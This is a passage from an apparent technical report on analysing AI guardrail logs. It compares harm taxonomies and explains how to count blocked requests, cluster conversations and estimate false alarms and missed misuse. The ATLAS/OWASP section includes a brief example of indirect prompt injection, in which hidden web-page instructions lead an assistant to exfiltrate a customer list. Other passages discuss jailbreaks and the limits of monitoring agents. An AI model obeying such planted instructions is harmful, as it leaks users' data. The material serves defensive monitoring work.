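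Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains that Llama Guard receives its category definitions as text with each request, and that developers can rewrite them to suit their own service. Two logs may therefore both contain "S10", Llama Guard's code for hate, even though their operators defined hate differently. An analyst needs both definitions to compare the logs.

NVIDIA's researchers designed Aegis 2.0 around what operators want from a guardrail. They included categories because an application usually has to tell a user why it blocked a request. They separated harassment from hate, and sexual content involving minors from other sexual content, so that customers could moderate each one independently. They also found that a classifier given the nine finer categories became better at distinguishing safe from unsafe. A category can therefore be included because it helps the classifier, even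 if no one plans to count it.

The researchers combined requests for help with a crime and admissions of one in a single category, "Criminal Planning/Confessions". They included confessions because an admission might help prevent a more serious crime. But an analyst who saw a rise in this category would not know whether more people were planning crimes or confessing to them.

| Scheme | Origin of the categories | Number of categories | What receives a label |
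|---|---|---|---|
| AIR 2024 | Government and company policies | 314 at the most detailed level | Provisions in policy documents |
| AILuminate | Consensus in an open working group | 12 | A chatbot's response |
| Llama Guard 4 | MLCommons' hazards, plus one for code tools | 14 | A prompt or a response |
| Aegis 2.0 | Earlier guardrail schemes, plus annotators' suggestions | 12 core and 9 finer | A prompt, alone or with its response |

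Sources differ even on the number of categories in a single scheme. Aegis 2.0 has 21 named hazards, and adding "Other" makes 22, "Needs Caution" 23 and "Safe" 24. NVIDIA gives 23 for its 8-billion-parameter guardrail model, while *Nemotron Content Safety*, a page in Mozilla.ai's software documentation, gives 22 for NVIDIA's taxonomy, probably because it leaves out "Needs Caution". NVIDIA's newer Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety uses the same taxonomy as the 8-billion-parameter model, but the list of violated categories is optional, so an operator who doesn't request it will have a log of unsafe requests without categories.

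### Overlaps, severity and uncertain cases

Many requests fit several categories. The Aegis researchers give the example of someone who asks how to ship a bomb to a friend without getting caught, which their annotators labelled as both illegal weapons and criminal planning. The annotators were told to choose the smallest set of categories that fitted. The procedure for the three language models that judged responses was looser. A majority had to classify a response as unsafe, but the final label then included every category that any of the models had assigned, even if only one had assigned it. Category totals from such a system can add up to far more than the number of unsafe responses, so an operator should publish both.

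AILuminate's reviewers avoid the problem by deciding only whether a response is unacceptable under any category. This makes the overall count more reliable but the count for each hazard harder to interpret. The benchmark has 1,000 test prompts for each hazard. A response to a prompt about hate may be unacceptable because it defames somebody, so a poor result on the hate prompts doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbot wrote anything hateful.

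None of these categories measures how bad a violation is. AILuminate grades a chatbot by comparing its number of violating responses with a reference system's, and a chatbot with more than three times as many receives "Poor". Under nonviolent crimes, advice on vandalising a bus shelter and a plan for trafficking workers each count as one violation. Because a fall in minor violations can hide a rise in serious ones, an operator who wants to know whether misuse is becoming more serious has to record severity in a separate field, with its own written rules.

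Catch-all labels deserve an analyst's attention because their contents depend heavily on the settings. The Aegis researchers used the label "Needs Caution" for text without enough context to judge. Before training, they converted all of these labels to "Safe" to get a permissive classifier, and they note that the labels could be converted to "Unsafe" for a stricter one. The same annotations would then yield a higher count of violations. The contents of "Other" also change, since it includes malware and fraud when a developer uses a version of the Aegis instructions with only the core categories, but not when the developer uses the full list.

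Dual-use requests are harder to classify because the text may not show whether the user's purpose is legitimate. For example, a security tester with the owner's permission and an attacker without it could both type the web server request from the previous section. AILuminate's reviewers resolve some of these cases by judging how much the response adds to common knowledge. General information is acceptable unless the user shows malicious intent, but obscure details, or public facts assembled into a plan of action, are unacceptable even when the user seems innocent.

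By that test, the working exploit is a violation and general advice on securing a server is not. But the test measures what the answer contains, so a block for "cyber misuse" is weak evidence that the user meant harm. A single label that covers both the answer's content and the user's authorisation will count the security tester as an attacker, so an operator could record the two in separate fields and leave the authorisation field blank when it is unknown.

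### One request under three schemes

Suppose someone asks the company's assistant, "Could you write a friendly text from a parcel company asking my ex to confirm her new address?" The wording is mild, and a list of banned phrases would not catch it. The model writes the message. The table shows how a careful reviewer might label the exchange.

| Scheme | Likely labels | Total labels | Labels for privacy |
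|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Nonviolent crimes | 1 | 0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Fraud/Deception; PII/Privacy | 2 | 1 |
| AIR 2024, most detailed level | Deception; collecting location data; collecting personally identifiable information | 3 | 2 |

AILuminate's privacy category covers responses that contain private information, so it excludes a response that only tries to obtain some. Aegis 2.0 has a broader label for personally identifiable information (PII), and AIR 2024 counts each type of data separately. If an assistant gave 100 such responses in a month, each seeking two types of data, its operator could truthfully report 0 privacy violations under AILuminate, 100 under Aegis 2.0 or 200 under AIR 2024.

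If the model had refused all 100, AILuminate's reviewers would have recorded no violations, because a refusal is an acceptable response. Aegis annotators could still have marked the exchanges as unsafe because of the prompts. Another reviewer might also have added harassment, or chosen "Needs Caution" after deciding that the user wanted to return a box of belongings. Comparing two providers' category counts is therefore meaningless until someone has labelled the same sample of requests under both schemes.

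### Attack tactics from incident reports

Attack taxonomies require evidence about methods, and much of it comes from incidents. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind, Jigsaw and Google.org built such a taxonomy. They drew a first set of tactics from existing research. They then used a commercial-style monitoring tool, which gathers material from millions of social media posts, blogs and news sites, and searched by hand for articles published between January 2023 and early March 2024. Their keywords combined names such as "GPT" and "Midjourney" with words such as "abuse" and "fake". After they removed duplicates and irrelevant reports, 191 cases remained.

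Two of the researchers read each report independently and identified the tactics. They discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus, and revised the categories as new patterns emerged. The final labels don't show how often the two disagreed at first.

The taxonomy has two branches. One contains ten tactics that exploit what a system can do, such as impersonating a real person or running fake online personas. The other contains attacks on the AI system itself, such as jailbreaking and prompt injection, in which someone manipulates the text instructions given to a model. The researchers distinguished some tactics with simple questions, such as whether the output depicts a real person or an invented one. Two entries, sexual images of children and non-consensual sexual images of adults, are violation categories rather than methods. They can involve the same methods as other tactics,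 but the researchers separated them because of the damage they do and because providers generally forbid them whatever their use.

Marchal and colleagues found that nearly nine in ten cases exploited a system's ordinary capabilities rather than attacking the system. Impersonation was the most common tactic. The most frequent goals were influencing public opinion (27%), making money (21%) and fraud (18%). The paper describes these as shares of reported cases, but its table of goals adds up to 249 uses of a tactic, and a case could involve several tactics. The 27% for public opinion is 66 of those 249 uses, so it does not mean that 27% of the 191 cases had this goal.

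Attacks on AI systems accounted for 30 of the 249 uses, and 28 of those were research demonstrations. One of the other two aimed to stop AI developers from collecting artists' work without permission. The researchers warn that other attacks may have happened without being publicized.

Press reports are a biased sample, as Marchal and colleagues acknowledge. Journalists favour sensational stories and deepfakes of politicians, while companies may keep attacks on their systems private. Someone who quietly uses a model to disguise malicious code is unlikely to make the news. Some press cases also broke no provider's rules, such as activists' recreation of the voices of school shooting victims to campaign for gun control. A guardrail log has nearly the opposite bias. It can contain thousands of failed jailbreaks that no journalist would report, but it omits misuse that the guardrail didn't detect.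 Neither source can show what share of misuse involves each tactic. Marchal and colleagues' data also end in March 2024, before AI agents were widely available, so the percentages are out of date even where the categories remain useful.

### ATLAS, OWASP and NIST

Security teams often use a scheme that another organisation maintains, such as ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* describes ATLAS tactics as the attacker's goals at each stage and techniques as the methods for reaching them. Marchal and colleagues use "tactic" differently in their taxonomy, applying it to methods such as impersonation and jailbreaking.

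OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, ranks the ten most important risks for applications built on language models. NIST, the US standards agency, has a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage in a model's life when the attack occurs.

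Suppose an assistant reads a web page that contains hidden instructions, obeys them and sends a company's customer list to a stranger. An analyst might label the incident as follows:

| Scheme | What it classifies | Likely labels |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Steps in an attacker's operation | Indirect prompt injection; exfiltration of data through a tool |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2025) | Weaknesses in an application | Prompt injection; sensitive information disclosure; excessive agency |
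| NIST adversarial machine learning taxonomy (2025) | Types of attack | Indirect prompt injection that compromises privacy |

One incident has two labels in ATLAS, three in OWASP's list and one in NIST's taxonomy. These differences are reasonable because the schemes have different uses. An investigator reconstructing an intrusion wants the steps in order, a developer wants to know what to repair, and a researcher wants to compare the attack with others of its type. *MITRE ATLAS*, an anonymous web page, reports that a mapping now links ATLAS to all ten categories in OWASP's separate list for AI agents. A mapping can translate labels, but it can't convert counts if several techniques correspond to one risk.

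The request for a fake parcel message would probably receive no label under any of these three schemes. The user asked politely and the model complied, so nobody attacked the AI system. The message would count as "counterfeit" in Marchal and colleagues' taxonomy because it imitates a real company. A log that records only attacks on the system can show few incidents in a month when users obtain many scam messages.

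ATLAS also includes attacks that nobody has yet used against a real target. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a field for how much evidence supports each technique, with "feasible" for those that have worked only in research. An operator who found such a technique in its log would learn something new about attackers if the label was correct. The operator could test the guardrail's labelling by running known attacks. MITRE (2026) reports that it has written code that emulates attacks such as prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and that it plans to release the code.

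### When categories change

New attacks require new labels, and ATLAS has grown quickly. MITRE counted 66 techniques in the version it released in September 2025, and Vectra AI counts 84 in the November version, after an update that added 14 techniques for AI agents. The number of different techniques in a company's log could rise over those months simply because analysts had more labels to choose from.

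Splitting a category causes a more obvious break. MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, covers attacks on ordinary computer systems, and Anthropic has used it to classify the activity of accounts it banned. For years ATT&CK grouped attempts to avoid detection under a tactic called Defense Evasion. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April announced that this tactic had been split, and ThreatCluster's *ATT&CK v19 Release Introduces Major Changes in Defense Evasion Tactics* gives the new names as Stealth and Defense Impairment. The new version took effect on 28 April 2026, according to MITRE's *Version History*.

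In an invented log, analysts label 300 incidents as Defense Evasion in March. In May, attackers do exactly the same things, but analysts use new categories and label 180 incidents as Stealth and 150 as Defense Impairment. Defense Evasion seems to have stopped, and two new problems seem to have started. The new categories add up to 330, which looks like a 10% increase, but 30 incidents have both labels. The analysts can recover the correct total of 300 only by counting incident identifiers, which requires individual records and not just monthly totals.

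Even then, the analyst can't say how many of March's 300 incidents were Stealth without rereading them, which is impossible if the operator deleted their content after 30 days. Merging categories causes the reverse problem. An analyst can add Llama Guard's separate counts for elections and specialized advice to approximate AILuminate's single category, but can't separate elections from AILuminate's combined count.

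Operators can limit how much a change in category rules distorts trend comparisons if they plan before the change. They can label a random sample of requests under both the old and new rules to estimate how many move between categories. Suppose reviewers relabel 200 requests that the old rules classified as fraud, and 150 remain fraud while 50 become privacy violations. The operator should then expect the change to reduce the fraud count by about a quarter, before adding requests that move into fraud from other categories. The operator also has to keep the old definitions and mark the date of the change on every chart.

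MITRE publishes a detailed list of changes with each release, including a machine-readable version, and guidance on moving to the new tactics. The changes are frequent. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists 227 techniques for attacks on company networks, five more than in April.

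## How blocked requests are grouped and reviewed

Guardrail logs record each decision separately. Before analysts can say who tried to misuse a service and how, they have to remove entries that didn't come from real users, combine entries about the same event, group similar cases and read some of them. Each step changes the totals, so a provider's count of "blocked attacks" depends on choices that few readers know about.

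### From records to cases

Analysts first remove the company's own traffic. Developers send test prompts, and red teams, the people a company asks to attack its system, can trigger thousands of blocks in an afternoon. The safest method is to exclude accounts that testers have registered, because excluding requests that look like tests would also remove requests from attackers who copy published test prompts. The test records are worth keeping in a separate file, because the testers know what they sent and can check whether the guardrail labelled it correctly.

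The next step is to merge retries. Some providers return a block as an error, and many applications automatically resend a request after an error, so one blocked request can leave five records within a few seconds. A simple rule is to treat identical text from the same account as one attempt if it arrives within ten minutes of the previous copy, and store the number of repeats. Reworded requests should stay separate, because someone who asks for the same malware in 12 different ways is probably looking for a gap in the guardrail, and merging the attempts would hide that.

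Analysts then use the identifiers in the log to group requests by conversation and account. A request to delete a server's logs is routine by itself, but it looks suspicious after three questions about breaking into that server. Finally, they group similar cases, label the groups, send a selection to human reviewers and use the findings to correct the written policy and the classifier.

### One thousand blocks in four units

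Suppose an analyst at the company with the million-request assistant exports 1,000 records of requests blocked for cyber misuse, with test traffic already removed. Careful reviewers later determine where each request came from.

| Source of the blocks | Blocks | Attempts after merging retries | Conversations | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A script that resends one request for malware, each time in a new conversation | 700 | 1 | 700 | 1 |
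| Programmers asking how to protect their own servers | 200 | 200 | 40 | 20 |
| People who each made one violating request | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| People who each made one harmless request | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 301 | 840 | 121 |
| **Share violating** | 75% | 17% | 89% | 42% |

All four percentages are correct. Three quarters of the blocks stopped a violating request, but most of the blocked accounts belonged to people who had done nothing wrong. The company should count accounts to find out how many customers it has wrongly blocked, and merged attempts to find out how many different cases reviewers face. Conversations are a poor unit here because the script opened a new one every time.

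The first column would also total 1,000 if 1,000 people had each triggered one block, or if the script had sent everything.

If the script's owner had spread the 700 requests over 700 accounts, the table would show 820 accounts, even though the number of people would be the same. The choice of unit also matters for ordinary usage. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool from about 235,000 people, or 1.7 sessions each on average, so counting sessions would overstate the number of users by about 70%.

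### How Clio groups conversations

On a large service, nobody can read every case, and many cases contain private information. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to group conversations without analysts reading them. The system usually starts from a random sample of all conversations, including those that no guardrail blocked.

It first extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation. A program can count some of them, such as the number of turns, while a language model extracts others, such as what the user wanted. For the fake parcel message in the previous section, the model might write: "The user asked for a text message imitating a delivery company to obtain someone's address." The model is instructed to leave out names and other identifying details.

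Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The parcel request would be near a request for a fake bank message even if the two shared few words. An algorithm called k-means then divides the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters, k. It assigns each embedding to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats this until the assignments stop changing.

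A language model then names and describes each cluster. It receives 50 summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside, so it can describe what sets the group apart. Clio also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad topics to thousands of narrow ones. Tamkin and colleagues keep their values of k secret because an attacker could use them to estimate how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

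When Clio is used for research, it discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts, and a model removes any cluster whose description contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

Those thresholds would also discard a lone user's request for a nerve agent. Anthropic's safety staff therefore run Clio without them and can trace the results to individual accounts, though only a few authorised people have access. Even then, Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio finds patterns across many conversations and is no use for spotting a single case of extreme misuse.

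Clustering can, however, find misuse in which no single request breaks a rule. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's public summary, describes a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. Each conversation was acceptable by itself, so there was no reason for a guardrail that checked them one at a time to block any. Anthropic's staff investigated the accounts and removed them for coordinated abuse. Similar clustering might help the company find the owner of the 700 accounts.

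The counting unit affects Clio's samples too. In some studies, Tamkin and colleagues sampled the model's replies and kept one per conversation, which made longer conversations more likely to be included. In others, including their study of safety classifiers, they sampled conversations directly, so each was equally likely to be included. If people who misuse the service tend to have longer conversations, the first method will make misuse look more common.

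Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices. At that rate, a million conversations would cost less than $500, so expense is a weak reason for an operator to cluster only its blocked requests.

### Checks of Clio's labels

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio both on real conversations and on synthetic ones that Claude had written on known topics.

| Task | Material | Result |
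|---|---|---|
| Assign conversations to known topics | 19,476 synthetic conversations on ordinary topics | 94% correct |
| Assign conversations to known topics | 19,488 synthetic conversations on harmful topics | 84% correct |
| Summarise a conversation | 200 real conversations | Human reviewers judged 96% accurate |
| Score how concerning a conversation is, from 1 to 5 | The same 200 | Rank correlation of 0.84 with human scores |
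| Put conversations in the right cluster | 5,904 real assignments | About 3% did not clearly belong |

The 84% figure is more relevant than the 94% figure to an analyst of blocked requests. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that some of the drop came from Claude's reluctance to discuss harmful topics, which affected both its labelling and the quality of the test conversations. Some of the harmful categories also overlapped.

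The correlation of 0.84 shows that the model and the reviewers ranked the conversations similarly. It doesn't show that they would agree on which conversations cross a given threshold, because a model that scored everything one point too high could still have a perfect rank correlation. Anthropic's safety tools had flagged half of the 200 conversations, so the sample contained far more concerning material than ordinary traffic, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The validation also doesn't compare human reviewers with each other, so it is unclear whether a second person would have matched the first any better than the model did.

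Tamkin and colleagues then compared Clio with Anthropic's safety classifiers on a random sample of 500,000 conversations. Across clusters, the average concern score had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged, but the clusters where the two measures diverged were more informative.

Clusters with many flags but low concern scores, which suggested false alarms, included people asking for help with their own résumés, programmers with questions about security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing their characters' combat statistics. Other clusters had high concern scores but few flags, which suggested misses. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit content, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

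This comparison works well for finding classifier errors but poorly for counting them, because it treats the model's concern score as correct and a cluster average doesn't identify which conversations broke the rules. Some of the other 69% of role-play conversations may have followed them. If the classifiers and the scoring model both miss some kind of misuse, its cluster will score low on both measures, and the two will appear to agree.

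### Successors and similar systems

Anthropic has begun to let outsiders use Clio, which it renamed "Anthropic Insights" in August 2026. The company's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation but received only the grouped answers. Anthropic found that a badly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations.

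The groups therefore tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. The Stanford study, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), used 10,000 of these conversations to check whether the questions produced meaningfully different answers for different conversations. Questions can pass that test and still produce wrong answers. WildChat also contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that had worked on WildChat gave misleading answers when applied to real users.

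Other providers have built similar systems. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports recovering medical details from up to 65% of synthetic target conversations in a local copy of Clio, and questions whether the layers of privacy protection in such systems are sufficient. An outside team that Anthropic hired to audit the pilot's data could not identify any users. Anthropic nevertheless plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which will also hide more small-scale misuse from outside researchers.

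A system from Google Research offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use differential privacy, which limits how much any single conversation can affect the published results. For any two datasets that differ by one conversation, and any possible set of results E:

P(E with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(E without it) + δ

The same limit applies when the two datasets are swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the less anyone can learn about whether a particular conversation was in the data.

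Urania adds random noise when it finds cluster centres and counts the members of each cluster, and it skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold. For the remaining clusters, a language model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. Urania then adds noise to the keyword counts and writes each cluster's description using only the most frequent keywords.

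This protection would make misuse harder to analyze. A new attack method can't appear in a description if no keyword on the list fits it, and noise distorts small clusters most, which may well be where the serious misuse is. The guarantee also covers one conversation at a time, so a person with hundreds of conversations gets weaker protection than a person with one.

AI agents, which may take hundreds of actions for one user, need a different approach. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes early research on summarizing this activity in stages for safety monitoring. Anthropic reports that its investigators used this method with Clio to find misuse that its standard detection had missed. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that agents are substantially harder for language models to monitor than chatbots,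 so it is hard to say how reliable such labels are for agents.

### Errors by language models that label logs

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how such labels go wrong. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when nothing is wrong. The appendix's instructions for naming clusters also favour descriptions of harmful behaviour, which helps to reveal real harms but labels some harmless conversations as concerning. For example, ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice".

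An analyst can easily make this error worse by asking the labelling model "What harm did the user seek?", which seems a natural question because every record in the file is a block. The model might then describe the programmers' 200 questions about their own servers as attempts to probe server defences, and the report would present the guardrail's false alarms as attacks. Adding "no violation" as a possible answer lets the model label a block as a false alarm.

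Anthropic also advises against using cluster sizes to measure how common a harm is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so if a group of fraud cases shrinks from 600 in May to 450 in June, the cases may only have been divided differently. Each conversation is also placed in a single cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude's website cover several topics. If a user asks for a birthday poem and then for malware, the conversation may appear only under poetry. In the incomplete summaries that Tamkin and colleagues found, however, the model had usually kept the more harmful requests. Anthropic recommends counting with fixed categories, then using clusters to explore what each category contains.

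Accuracy on one question is also weak evidence of accuracy on another. Tamkin and colleagues checked clusters about conversation topics. According to Anthropic, they did not validate clusters about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, so the published accuracy figures shouldn't be cited for those. An operator that uses a model to label attack tactics needs to do its own comparison with human labels.

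### Which cases people read

Human reviewers have time for only a fraction of the cases and often start with the highest-scoring ones. This is a sensible way to stop serious misuse quickly, but the cases they review are not representative of the log as a whole.

In the earlier example, 51 of the 301 merged attempts were violating. Suppose 31 of these are among the 50 attempts with the highest scores and the other 20 are among the remaining 251. Reviewers who read only the top 50 will find that 62% are violating. If they also read a random 50 of the rest, they can expect to find about 4 more violations, or 35 in 100 attempts overall. But each attempt in the random group represents about five of the remaining 251, so the correct estimate is 31 + 4 × (251 ÷ 50), or about 51 of 301, which is the 17% in the table. This calculation requires the operator to record why each case went to a reviewer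 and how likely it was to be selected.

Reviewing only blocked requests leaves out all the misuse that the classifier allowed, and reweighting the blocked requests cannot correct for that. Reviewers may find harmless requests that were blocked, which are a reason to raise the blocking threshold, but they will not see the missed misuse that would be a reason to lower it. If the company then trains its classifier on the reviewed cases, all the examples of misuse will be of kinds that the classifier already catches. Random audits of allowed traffic, which the next section covers, can supply examples of the kinds it misses.

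Reviewers who know that the guardrail blocked every request in their queue may look for a violation until they find one. Mixing in some allowed requests and hiding the guardrail's decision reduces this risk.

Disagreement between reviewers matters most when it concerns a whole group of cases. Suppose the policy is unclear about whether the programmers may ask questions about their own servers. If reviewers count these questions as violations, the violating share of merged attempts rises from 17% to 83%. Someone has to clarify the policy, because extra reading wouldn't settle the matter. Until then, the operator should keep each reviewer's original label alongside the final decision, to show which results depend on the disputed rule.

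### From findings to changes

Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older page, describes people reviewing edge cases and auditing the company's automated systems. The more recent *Threat Intelligence*, also from Anthropic, says that after staff detect suspicious activity, investigators work out what the person was doing and, if they can, who it was. They ban the accounts involved and use the findings to improve classifiers, policies and product safeguards. Before launching Claude's ability to operate a computer, Anthropic also prepared a narrower response than a ban, which was to disable that tool for accounts showing signs of misuse.

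Uber's work on its guardrail provides a rare measurement of how much such feedback helps. Pal and colleagues examined messages that the guardrail had wrongly allowed or blocked, then tightened and clarified its list of permitted uses. One revision cut the share of messages wrongly allowed from 9.9% to 4.7%, while the share wrongly blocked stayed at roughly 3.7%. These figures come from a benchmark of mostly synthetic messages, so the gain on Uber's real traffic could be larger or smaller. An operator who repeats the exercise should test the new rules on cases not used in the revision, as Pal and colleagues did in a further check.

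Their next change, adding a list of forbidden uses, was less successful. It caught slightly more of the messages that should have been blocked, but raised the share of legitimate messages wrongly blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%.

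## Estimating false alarms and missed misuse

Uber could count its guardrail's errors because every message in its benchmark already had a correct label. Live traffic has no such labels, so an operator has to read samples of blocked and allowed requests to estimate how many harmless ones its guardrail blocked and how many harmful ones it allowed.

### A month of one million requests

Suppose 1,000 of the million requests the company's assistant receives in a month are harmful. The guardrail has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

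| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 900 | 4,995 | 5,895 |
| Allowed | 100 | 994,005 | 994,105 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 5,895 blocked requests, 900 are harmful, so precision is about 15%. The guardrail allows 99.5% of harmless requests, yet about 17 of every 20 blocks are false alarms. There are 999 harmless requests for each harmful one, so blocking just 0.5% of them produces more false alarms than there are harmful requests.

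Precision therefore depends on the traffic as well as the guardrail. Epidemiologists have the same problem with tests for rare diseases, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formula, here in the terms used for guardrails:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

With recall and the false-positive rate fixed at 90% and 0.5%, precision changes as follows:

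| Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|
| 57% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 95% |
| 1% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 15% |
| 0.01% | 2% |

The top row is typical of a laboratory test. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guardrail models on a benchmark in which 57% of the prompts are unsafe. It ranked the models by F1, a score that combines precision and recall, and the best model scored 91% on prompts. The company's guardrail would have an F1 of about 95% on a test with that mix and 26% on its own traffic, even with the same error rates on safe and unsafe prompts in both cases.

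Precision can also vary between categories. In the previous section, 75% of 1,000 blocks for cyber misuse were correct. If those blocks came from this month, only 150 of the other 4,895 were correct, a precision of 3%. Recall depends on whether the company counts requests or attempts. One script sent 700 of the correctly blocked cyber requests. If the company counts those 700 as one attempt and every other harmful request as a separate attempt, the guardrail caught 201 of 301 attempts, so its recall is 67% by attempt and 90% by request.

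### What reviewers can learn from the blocks

Reviewers can estimate precision by reading a random sample of the 5,895 blocks. A sample of 400 would give an estimate within about 3.5 percentage points, at 95% confidence. Meta's *Precision* describes a similar method for social media, in which the company samples content it has acted against to estimate how much of it broke the rules.

The same reading gives a good estimate of the false-positive rate. If 4,995 blocks are false alarms, the operator divides that number by the number of harmless requests, which is close to the total number of requests when misuse is rare. Even if the guardrail had missed 9,000 harmful requests instead of 100, the false-positive rate would still be 0.50%.

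As with Services A and B in the first section, the blocks can't reveal recall, which depends on the misses:

recall = 900 ÷ (900 + misses)

If 900 of the 5,895 blocks stopped real misuse, recall is 90% with 100 misses, 50% with 900 misses, and 10% with 8,100 misses. Recall can't be calculated from the number of blocks alone, because that number is the same in all three cases.

Of the hate speech Facebook removed, its systems found over 97% before any user reported it (Facebook, 2021). But the company said that this rate did not show what it missed, and that it preferred to measure how much violating content people saw.

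### Correcting the block share

An operator may know what share of requests its guardrail blocked without having read any of them. If it also has estimates of recall and specificity from a test, it can estimate prevalence with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the two sources of positive results. For a guardrail, these are correct blocks and false alarms:

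block share = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Collecting the terms that contain prevalence gives:

block share = prevalence × (recall + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

prevalence = (block share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

The company's block share is 0.5895%, its recall is 90% and its specificity is 99.5%, so the estimate is 0.000895 ÷ 0.895, or 0.10%. This is correct, but small errors in the inputs can change it considerably.

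| Assumed recall | Assumed specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.5% | 0.10% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 0.21% |
| 90% | 99.4% | −0.01% |
| 45% | 99.5% | 0.20% |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in specificity has about the same effect on the estimate as halving recall. A specificity of 99.4% gives a negative number of harmful requests, because false alarms alone would account for more blocks than the guardrail made. Edwards and colleagues explain that impossible results like this mean the assumed rates could not have produced the observed share.

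The formula fails if recall equals the false-positive rate, because the denominator is zero. Such a guardrail would block harmful and harmless requests at the same rate, so the share of requests it blocks would not depend on how many were harmful.

Edwards and colleagues describe a health study in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Correcting for test errors lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the test's specificity, which another study had estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

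The company would need a much larger study. If it estimated specificity from 10,000 requests known to be harmless, its prevalence estimate would be 0.10% plus or minus about 0.15 percentage points, even if it knew recall exactly. Reducing the margin to 0.01 points would take about 2.4 million harmless requests, more than two months of its traffic.

Reading a sample of blocks is an easier solution. If 15% of the 5,895 blocks are correct, the guardrail caught about 900 harmful requests, and dividing by a recall of 90% gives a total of about 1,000. This calculation doesn't require specificity, but it still depends on recall. Edwards and colleagues consider the lack of suitable information about a test's error rates perhaps the largest barrier to using the correction, since those rates must also hold for the population under study. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation of pandemic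 surveillance, describes the estimator as unbiased in large samples only if the test's characteristics remain constant over time, and a guardrail's may change.

### Random samples of allowed traffic

To measure recall on its own traffic, the company has to look for misses among the 994,105 requests the guardrail allowed. It can draw a random audit sample and have careful reviewers label each request under the written policy.

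The method comes from social media. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) explained that the company sampled content and labelled it to estimate how much should not have been there. Facebook (2019) compared this with measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. According to Meta, reviewers label samples of content views, and the company publishes the result as a 95% confidence range, such as 18 to 20 violating views per 10,000.

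Facebook calls this measure prevalence, but it counts only violating content that people saw, so it excludes anything Facebook removed first. The closest equivalent for the guardrail is the rate of missed harmful requests, 100 in a million (0.01%), rather than the rate of all harmful requests, 1,000 in a million (0.1%). An operator that uses Facebook's method should state which rate it is reporting.

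Measuring rare violations requires very large samples. About one in 9,900 of the company's allowed requests is a miss, so a random sample of 3,000 allowed requests would contain no misses about three times in four. A sample with no misses therefore doesn't show that the guardrail misses nothing.

When a random sample of allowed requests contains no misses, the rule of three gives the highest plausible miss rate. If a share p of all allowed requests are misses, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and medical researchers use it to plan safety studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, used it to show that if none of 1,250 patients had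 liver problems, the true rate could still be as high as 2.4 per 1,000.

For the company, finding no misses in a sample of 3,000 requests gives an upper limit of 0.1%, or about 1,000 misses among all 994,105 allowed requests. The guardrail's recall could therefore be anywhere from 48% to 100%. If an auditor reported "no misses found" without the sample size, readers could not work out this limit.

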